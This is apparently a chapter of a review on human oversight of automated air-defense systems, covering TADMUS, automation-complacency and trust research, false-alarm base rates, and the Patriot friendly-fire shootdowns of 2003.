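Track symbols became standard on warships, but it is less certain that the TADMUS system did. Schmorrow described it in 1998 as a prototype, with a formal shipboard test planned for 1999. In *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) wrote that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them. The program is therefore better evidence of what a CIC display could do than of what crews had at sea.

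The system's designers wanted to support decisions without automating them, and avoided filtering the data. Even so, the system labeled each track a threat or a non-threat and ordered the tracks. That order affects which tracks an officer examines first and, in a crowded sky, which ones the officer never examines.

St. John, Smallman and colleagues tested a stronger version of this idea in 2005. Their program rated every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of those it considered less threatening. Twenty-seven experienced Navy users responded to threatening aircraft about 25% faster with dimming than without it, and 25 of them preferred dimming. It had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats, because they distrusted the program's ratings and spot-checked the dimmed symbols. This is good evidence that a ranking can direct users' attention without determining their judgments.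 But these users were testing the display in an experiment, and a crew that has seen the ratings prove right for months may stop checking.

Suppose a crew has time to examine only ten of 40 tracks and, without help, finds 70% of the dangerous ones. If a computer ranks the tracks by threat and puts 95% of the dangerous ones in its top ten, a crew that follows the ranking does much better. But no one looks at the remaining 5%, because the computer has marked them as harmless. An enemy who knows the ranking rules can also try to get into that 5% by flying like an airliner.

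When the computer ranks a friendly aircraft as a threat, the crew will look at it, but they will see the same data that produced the ranking. The basis for assessment was supposed to help by listing the evidence against the computer's ranking, and officers thought it would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft when they had time to use it. During the scenarios, however, they mostly used the top half of the screen, which supported quick decisions, and the counter-evidence was in the bottom half. Afterwards they asked for a way to override the system's priorities and threat assessments.

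## Situation awareness and revised levels of automation, 1980s–2010s

The TADMUS designers wanted officers to keep making the decisions while a computer sorted the tracks. Other researchers, mostly outside air defense, were studying what happens to people when a computer does nearly all of the work. The best-known account came from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) took most of its examples from industrial plants and a few from aircraft cockpits.

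### The hardest work and no practice at it

Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the abilities people need for both jobs.

An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct the error. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they should be more skilled than average.

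Operators also need to understand the current state of the process, which takes time. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research to argue that no one can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. This is too strong, because his participants detected fewer signals over time but still detected some. Her other objection to monitoring applies even when the person stays attentive. Engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can, so the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgment was too poor to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule the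 computer.

Bainbridge thought a process that was cheap to stop should shut down automatically. A process that could fail within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, and if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build it. For slower failures she recommended frequent simulator practice. Because no simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, she thought operators should practice general strategies. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

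These remedies are hard to apply in air defense. Stopping is not always safe, because a battery that holds fire may let a missile through. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a misclassified aircraft appears on the screen as an ordinary symbol.

Her paper offered few data to support its argument. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, a report for the Army by Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), gave an early sign that the argument applied to Patriot. Patriot personnel had told the researchers that operators were bored in the fully automated mode and lacked confidence in it.

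### Measuring what operators know

Situation awareness is the usual name for the current picture that Bainbridge's operators built before a shift. The most widely used definition has three levels and came from research on military aircraft by Mica Endsley, an American engineer.

1. Perception: an operator knows that a track is at 7,000 feet and has been higher each time they looked.
2. Comprehension: the operator understands that this fits an airliner climbing after takeoff.
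3. Projection: the operator expects it to pass overhead at about 14,000 feet.

An error at one level carries over to the next. Captain Rogers's conclusion that an aircraft was attacking the Vincennes made sense given the descent his crew reported, but the report was false.

Endsley introduced her method of measuring situation awareness in 1988. Experimenters freeze a simulation at moments that participants can't predict, blank the displays and ask questions about all three levels of awareness. They compare the answers with the simulator's record. The method avoids relying on what people remember after an incident, a reliance that seriously weakened the Vincennes evidence.

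The method has its own bias, because it tests what people hold in memory. An officer who can find a track's altitude at a glance has little reason to memorize it and will score poorly when asked for it after the screen goes blank. The questions may also teach participants what to watch.

### Missing what the computer misses

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reported an experiment for the Navy and NASA on how well people back up an automated monitor. Twenty-four adults did three cockpit tasks on one screen. They kept a target centered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected most of the faults. Participants had to catch the rest. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults.

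The computer always caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. The experiment lasted two hours over four sessions, and the computer stopped monitoring for the last 20 minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block people with variable automation caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while people with constant automation continued to do poorly. When the computer stopped monitoring, the constant-automation groups improved but did not catch up.

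The researchers called this complacency. But people whose computer consistently missed seven of every 16 faults did no better than those whose computer consistently missed two, so high reliability alone can't explain it. The experimenters had also told every group to concentrate on the two manual tasks, which may have lowered detection in general but can't explain the difference between the groups.

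Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Complacency therefore seems to require competing work. This finding applies better to a warship's officer who is also fighting gunboats than to a Patriot crew on a quiet night. Even the more reliable automation missed a fault about every five minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who wait days for an error.

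### Taking over after a breakdown

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people perform after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions at one of five levels of automation, from no help to full automation. The help came from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. When the system failed, people who had used more automation generally did worse. They had perceived the information about as well as the others but understood it less well, which Endsley and Kiris attributed to the change from active to passive work.

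The experiment encouraged designers to choose intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and David Kaber examined this idea in 1999 with 30 people handling moving targets on a radar-like display. They used ten ways of dividing four jobs between person and computer: monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out.

Automating the last job helped most while everything worked, but it slowed recovery when the automation failed. Having the person and the computer generate options together was worse than leaving it to either one alone. People had better situation awareness when the computer chose the option. The effect depended on which job the computer did, so these results don't support a simple rule that the middle of the scale is best.

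### Experiments with air-defense tasks

Chinnis and colleagues ran one of the few early experiments on sharing air-defense work with a computer. Twenty-four people from local schools and universities identified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. The computer combined four cues, each of which was correct 60% of the time. Participants could also learn a fifth cue, the side of the screen an aircraft came from, which was correct 76% of the time. The computer did not use this cue, which represented the outside knowledge that Patriot operators are supposed to contribute.

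Each participant tried three arrangements. In the manual arrangement, the person identified every aircraft. With override, the computer identified every aircraft and the person could reverse its decision, as in Patriot. With screening, the computer identified an aircraft only when at least three of its cues agreed, and left the rest to the person. The table gives the share of best available decisions on aircraft for which the computer's cues were evenly split. The computer alone would have scored 50% on these by guessing.

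| Arrangement | 6 aircraft on screen | 15 aircraft on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Override | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Screening | 72.2% | 70.9% |

With 15 aircraft on the screen, screening was clearly better than manual work (p = 0.005), but its advantage over override was less certain (p = 0.074). The comparison also favors screening, because it counts only the aircraft that screening referred to the person. For another fifth of the aircraft, three of the computer's cues pointed one way and the fifth cue the other. The fifth cue was the better guide, right 58% of the time, but screening didn't refer these aircraft to the person, because a computer that can flag only conflicts among its own cues misses mistakes on which they agree.

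In 1990 Crocoll and Coury compared two kinds of computer aid in another aircraft-identification task. One gave an assessment of an aircraft, and the other recommended what to do about it. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, performance declined least among people who had received only an assessment. This supports the TADMUS designers' preference for status displays over command displays.

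*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated air attack. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release, an arrangement that resembles Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and the researchers recommended leaving weapon release to the pilot. Faster responses on that task don't show that a pilot would notice if the computer had identified the wrong target.

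None of these experiments tested working air-defense crews. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, Hawley (1994) identified loss of situation awareness and decay of skill as the main human problems in automated air defense, and found few facilities suitable for studying them. His company was building a simulator on a personal computer for such studies. In 2005 Hawley and colleagues still relied largely on research from cockpits, factories and laboratories to explain these problems to the Army.

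### Rating each stage separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single position on the ten-level scale.

Designers can also use the model to choose a profile. They first consider how each level would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. The model allows them to keep a person involved even if this might make the system perform below its theoretical best.

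The table applies the four stages to Patriot.

| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar finds and tracks objects by itself | The same |
| Analyzing it | The computer classifies each track and can also identify it, and the operator may override the identity | The same |
| Deciding | The computer ranks targets and recommends engagements, and the operator approves | The computer chooses, and the operator may stop it |
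| Acting | The computer launches and guides the missile | The same |

Changing the mode affects only the decision stage. According to Chinnis and colleagues, the computer's most automated identification setting in the 1980s handled the analysis stage by weighting IFF response, speed, altitude and passage over restricted areas and combining them into a verdict. The officer could change the weights or override the verdict but in most cases was unlikely to do either.

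On the Vincennes, unlike in Patriot, people did most of the analysis. Better access to the recorded altitude would have helped the Vincennes crew, but a Patriot crew with a misclassified track needs evidence that doesn't come from the computer's classification.

The stages are also less independent in Patriot than the model implies, because a misclassification can change which column of the table applies to a track.

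### What more automation costs when it fails

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated the correlation between more automation and better results, on a scale from −1 to +1. One of the researchers had also helped develop the four-stage model.

When the automation worked, performance was generally better with more of it (+0.51, from 16 experiments). When it failed and people had to do the task themselves, performance was worse with more automation (−0.34, from nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29, from 11), although four experiments found no effect and two found an improvement.

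The evidence for the costs is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The analysts used one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for breakdowns and 0.10 for situation awareness. Some experiments had no direct measure of situation awareness, so the analysts counted errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs that people had lost it. Those errors therefore can't be used as evidence that losing awareness causes mistakes.

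The most quoted finding is that the harm from automation rises sharply when it goes beyond analyzing information and starts choosing actions. For experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured such performance, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The idea is plausible and agrees with Crocoll and Coury's result, but two experiments from one group can't establish it.

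The finding is also hard to apply to Patriot. The computer recommends engagements in both modes, so both are past the boundary. In the meta-analysis, the automation failed completely and people then did the task by hand. A Patriot crew can't guide an interceptor by hand. The failure it has most reason to fear is a wrong classification from a system that otherwise works.

If a step up in automation brings a gain *G* when it works and an extra loss *L* when it fails, it is worthwhile when the probability of failure is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *G*, for example, the automation must fail less than 1% of the time. Engineers can make failures rarer, but if Bainbridge was right, operators then get less practice and each failure causes a larger loss.

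Research on other kinds of automation has not settled how large these effects are. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies of partly automated cars found problems with drivers' mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### The dispute over levels

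Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 to the practice of dividing tasks between people and machines. They argued that it treats automation as a substitute for human work, when automating part of a job changes the rest and creates unplanned work, such as keeping track of what the computer is doing. Like Jordan in 1963, they wanted designers to ask how people and machines could work together.

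*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to human factors itself. Specialists in the field often treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, but their own procedures and designs succeed only because people adapt them to circumstances.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy because it thought they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with people. It also pointed out that one system can carry out different functions at different levels at the same time. The board preferred to examine how the division of responsibility between people and computers should change over a mission and across ranks of command.

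Dekker and Woods's criticism applies more strongly to the 1951 list than to the four-stage model, which already addresses part of it by allowing a different level of automation for each stage. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also wrote in 2000 that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. In 2008 they defended situation awareness, workload and trust as distinct concepts that researchers can measure and use to make testable predictions.

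Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment with Endsley, later doubted that levels-of-automation models were much use in design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplified and more detailed versions of the model could meet some of these concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, largely agreed with Kaber. They found a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and observations of real work, and wanted researchers to move away from artificial tasks.

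This last criticism matters most for air defense, because most of the evidence for the models came from students. The four stages are still a useful way to describe Patriot, but they don't help a designer work out how an officer with a few seconds to act could find out that a classification is wrong. Dekker and Woods's question about teamwork is closer to that problem, but they did not offer a design either.

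## False alarms, trust and response to alerts, 1980s–2000s

An officer who can't check every classification has to decide how far to trust the computer when it labels a track hostile. The right amount of trust depends on how accurate the classifier is and on how rare enemies are.

### Why most hostile labels can be wrong

Suppose that friendly tracks outnumber enemy ones by 4,000 to one, roughly the ratio Patriot crews faced in Iraq in 2003. Suppose also that the computer labels 99% of enemy tracks and 0.1% of friendly ones hostile. The table shows the results for 100 enemy tracks and 400,000 friendly ones.

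| Track | Labeled hostile | Not labeled hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 99 | 1 |
| Friendly | 400 | 399,600 |

Only 99 of the 499 tracks labeled hostile, or about one in five, are enemies, even though the computer is right about 99.9% of all tracks. Friendly tracks are so numerous that even a tiny error rate among them produces about four times as many hostile labels as the enemies do. The absence of a hostile label is much better evidence, because only about one in 400,000 unlabeled tracks is an enemy.

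For half of its hostile labels to be correct, the computer could mislabel at most about one friend in 4,000. A stricter threshold might achieve this without better sensors. If the evidence followed the normal distributions of the basic signal detection model, the computer would still identify about 97% of enemies. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder may look hostile under any reasonable threshold, and designers often prefer extra false alarms to extra misses.

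The crew can also check the label against an independent source. If that source is right 90% of the time about both friends and enemies, and it also reports the track as hostile, the chance that the track is an enemy rises from 20% to 69%. When there is no time to check, a 20% chance still justifies firing if letting an enemy through is more than about four times as bad as shooting down a friend.

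An aid's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a crew should use it. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) discusses a rule of thumb from earlier reviews that aids help people if the aids are right at least 70% of the time and interfere below that. Monfort wanted more evidence before anyone applied this threshold, an average from very different studies, to target identification. The classifier in the table is right far more than 70% of the time, but a crew that obeyed it without checking would shoot at four friends for every enemy.

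### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when none does. A Patriot operator complies by treating a track as hostile because the computer labels it hostile, and relies on the computer by leaving an unlabeled track alone. In automatic mode, doing nothing about a hostile label has the same effect as complying.

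Ideally, compliance would depend only on the share of alerts that are correct, and reliance only on the share of silences that are correct. With the numbers above, a crew should check hostile labels carefully and spend little time on the other tracks.

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students monitor a simulated production process with the help of a warning indicator. The students only partly adapted to how informative the warnings were, and they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Such warnings were hardest to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging. Air-defense displays have this feature, since the symbol that marks a track's position also shows its identity.

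Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching a hard-to-read gauge for faults. Some had no aid, and others had one that gave a spoken alert when it detected a fault. Each student did 80 trials, 40 of which had a real fault. One aid made no errors. Another caught all 40 faults but gave 32 false alarms, so 44% of its alerts were false. A third gave no false alarms but missed 32 faults. The students knew what kind of error to expect, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right.

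| Measure | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a true alert | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alert | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with a correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a wrong silence | – | – | 5% |
| Time to respond to a true alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Misses had no detectable effect on compliance. But false alarms also reduced reliance. Even while the aid was silent, students with the false-alarm aid controlled the joystick worse than those with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. Although their aid caught every fault, they were worse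 at detecting faults than students who had no aid (d′ of 2.04, compared with 3.03).

The groups had only about eight people each, and each imperfect aid made just one kind of error. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler used aids that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". The researchers measured how far each cue shifted a student's threshold for declaring a threat, compared with the same student's threshold without cues.

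Raising the share of correct green cues from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones, though with 15 people in each group this is weak evidence of no effect. The same increase for red cues clearly increased reliance on green ones (p = 0.004). When a quarter of the red cues were false, students made no measurable use of the green cues, although 90% of those were correct. The idea that people notice false alarms more easily than misses does not explain this asymmetry well, because both kinds of error were equally visible in this experiment. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may instead fear causing a miss, and so stop relying on a silent system after errors of any kind.

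The students would also have scored better by following the cues alone. With the better aids, their d′ reached 2.39 at most, while the cues would have given 3.03.

### The cry-wolf effect

The loss of response after false alarms is known as the cry-wolf effect, after a 1984 book by the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, canceled it and then threatened them again. Bodily signs of fear, such as changes in heart rate, were weaker the second time, and he concluded that each false alarm makes the next warning less credible.

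Professionals at work may behave differently. In air traffic control, a computer alerts the controller when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records of 495 such alerts and found that 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

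The false-alert rate was almost the same as in Dixon's experiment, so a lower rate can't explain why the controllers did better. They follow the traffic continuously and can usually see whether two aircraft are converging, so they can dismiss a false alert without losing time on a true one. When a conflict was hard to visualize, they relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. A misclassified aircraft is closer to this case, because its path on the screen may not reveal the mistake. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the conference paper on the same research, notes that the comparison between centers is limited because there were only five.

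Other field studies found even more unnecessary alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en route centers were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. Their figures therefore can't show whether controllers had stopped heeding alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace to be false. Ignoring an alert there would almost always be harmless, but it could be dangerous if the alert were true.

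### Trust, misuse and automation bias

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is depending on it when one shouldn't, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. They used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a job without considering how this affects the people who remain. Hawley borrowed this last definition for "undisciplined automation", which he considered the starting point of Patriot's human problems.

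John Lee and Katrina See connected misuse and disuse to trust in 2004. They defined trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Calibrating trust means matching it to how reliable the system is in that situation. People tend to misuse systems they trust too much and avoid using those they trust too little.

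Lee and See also asked how specific a person's trust is. A Patriot operator may have good reason to trust the computer to guide an interceptor but to doubt its classification of an aircraft. An operator who trusts the whole system equally will misjudge one of these functions.

Trust alone doesn't determine how people use automation. A 2026 study by the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory found that pilots' answers to questions about trust were not enough to predict how they used it. A heavier mental workload made them more likely to comply with the automation.

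The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996 for accepting an automated aid's output without the checks the situation calls for. It can lead to an error of omission, when someone does nothing because the aid gave no alert, or an error of commission, when someone follows wrong advice. Complying with an alert or relying on the absence of one may be sensible, but automation bias is by definition a mistake. Hawley and colleagues explained the idea to air-defense commanders in their 2005 primer, warning that operators who depend on a computer's decisions may pay less attention to evidence against those decisions.

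The Vincennes has become a standard example of the opposite mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The inquiry doesn't support that account, because Aegis did not identify types of aircraft.

### Tests of combat identification aids

Armies wanted aids to help soldiers tell friend from enemy on the ground. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill in Oklahoma and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The students' aids were right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Whichever aid they had, misuse (relying on the aid when it was wrong) was twice as common as disuse (rejecting it when it was right), at 27% against 13%. Some of the misuse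 may not reflect trust, because a student who missed a soldier would agree with an aid that also missed him.

A device that queries a soldier's transponder has the same weakness as aircraft IFF, because an "unknown" result can mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a dead battery. In 2009 Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands had 24 people use a simulated version at different levels of reliability, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately. Across participants, reliance on the aid was related to how much they trusted it but not directly to how reliable they believed it was.

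In *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, a Motherboard article, Hollands described later Canadian tests of an automatic target-detection aid that could be biased toward one kind of identification. Soldiers who knew about the bias were more likely to follow it. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased.

The accuracy of claims about a system's testing matters because those claims can affect whether people follow its advice. In an experiment, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. They changed them nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested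 as when they were told it was still in testing. These claims made almost no difference in a comparison group of 702 young people with university experience from nine countries.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to a misleading description. They also changed their answers less often overall, which may reflect skill more than attitudes to AI. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the comparison group was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

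Research on missile targeting raised similar concerns. Cummings worked on the Navy's control display for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. A test of a simple decision aid for it revealed a potential for automation bias. In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues expected people planning missile strikes to depend more on automation when they were short of time. The participants did use it significantly more often, but the way they solved the problem didn't change significantly. Greater use of an aid under time pressure therefore doesn't prove that someone has stopped thinking.

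### Trust without feedback

The students in Dixon's experiment saw the right answer after every trial, and half the trials contained a real fault. Air-defense crews, however, rarely learn whether an aircraft labeled hostile really was, because they engage few aircraft and many suspicious ones fly away.

Even the results of those engagements can remain in dispute. Bertuccelli quotes a Patriot officer who said the system could shoot down anything that flies, and Theodore Postol of MIT, who thought its intercept rate might have been zero. The same study lists the lack of immediate feedback as a problem with the Patriot console, and notes that simulators did not train crews for false targets. If every track labeled hostile in a simulator is a real enemy, an operator can complete hundreds of engagements and learn that the label is always right.

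Crews have to rely on instructors and commanders to know how much to trust the system. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley this information did not reach operator training or procedures. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, its culture emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley's team based this account on inquiry documents, interviews and visits to training, and did not measure operators' trust directly. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also compares Patriot with Aegis in a case study of how an organization's policies and procedures contribute to automation bias.

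Wang's experiment suggests telling crews how reliable the labels are, but the correct figure would change with the ratio of friends to enemies. If friends outnumber enemies by 40 to one, the classifier described earlier is right about 96% of the time when it calls a track hostile. At 400 to one it is right about 71% of the time, and at 4,000 to one about 20%. A crew's well-founded trust in the label can therefore become dangerous as an enemy runs out of aircraft and missiles, even if the computer and its display stay the same.

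## Patriot's automatic mode and the friendly-fire losses of 2003

The logic behind Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first American system deployed against nuclear ballistic missiles, which the Army operated briefly in the 1970s. According to Hawley, Safeguard's crew gave permission to start and the computer then controlled most of the battle. That suited a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, because it was unlikely to hit a friendly aircraft there and letting a warhead through would be worse than almost any other mistake. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, hostile aircraft and missiles may all be present at once.

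### The advice against automatic mode

Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service in January 1984. Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. The studies suggested that it should not be preferred against aircraft, because its logic was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because engineers already had it from Safeguard, and because a war with the Soviet Union might require a mostly automated defense.

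The Gulf War of 1991 made automatic mode routine. The Army had been upgrading Patriot since 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which were too fast for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had destroyed 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional investigation concluded a year later that the true figure was no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

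The Army's confidence in automatic mode therefore grew out of a success that may have been mostly illusory. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown only that Patriot could hit missiles, not that it could tell them from friendly jets.

In 1992 Hawley was working on a project about automated command and control for the air-defense center at Fort Bliss. He wrote a paper that summarized research on people and automation and applied it to air defense. He had concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but by his own account he "got nowhere".

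Hawley recalls that after the losses of 2003 he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and that one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (the Iraq war). Readers can't easily check what the original predicted, because he and his colleagues published a version of it only in 2005. It probably predicted the kind of failure, since Bainbridge and others had already described how badly people monitor automation. It's less clear that it predicted the computer would mistake a descending jet for a missile.

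Over the next decade the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the console officers' training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow aircraft had "atrophied".

### False tracks before the invasion

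The coalition brought up to 40 American Patriot fire units and 22 from four other countries to Iraq, according to the public summary of a classified Defense Science Board study (2005). The units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. A crew that followed its assignment could therefore shoot down an aircraft only by mistaking it for a missile.

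The television reporter Robert Riggs spent the weeks before the invasion with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. His *Blue On Blue* (2004) describes radar screens that showed missiles where there were none and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. On one occasion, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the operations center shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

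The battalion reported the problem to higher command, and its commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice recognizing them. A battery in Jordan had seen the same problem earlier, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, no one had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

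### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23 (still March 22 in London, the date most accounts use), a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF's inquiry.

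The machine's error was to classify the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's computer recognized these missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria had to cover many such missiles from around the world and were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

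The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The board estimated that they had about one minute to decide, and thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track as its path changed if they had waited. But their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not taught them to spot false alarms. Hawley, writing in 2007, estimated that they had less than ten seconds to decide. The two figures may measure different intervals. The difference matters because a crew can make a second IFF query or a radio call in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds.

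The rules of engagement also contributed, because they allowed the battery to fire at an apparent anti-radiation missile in self-defense without further checking that it was one. The Tornado was following the speeds and heights set for aircraft returning to the base, but the planners had set these without considering the positions of the Patriot batteries.

Much of the information that could have corrected the mistake never reached the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its equipment for the encrypted signal, Mode 4, was working but received no reply from the Tornado.

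The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. It rejected early press reports that blamed the dead airmen for failing to switch the IFF on. It also found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. If the power failure disabled every IFF mode, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the aircraft.

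The Ministry's summary does not give the battery's firing mode, but it describes the crew deciding to launch, so automatic firing probably did not cause this loss. The error began with automatic classification, which works the same way in both modes.

### The F-16

On March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to U.S. Central Command's first statement, which Fox News carried.

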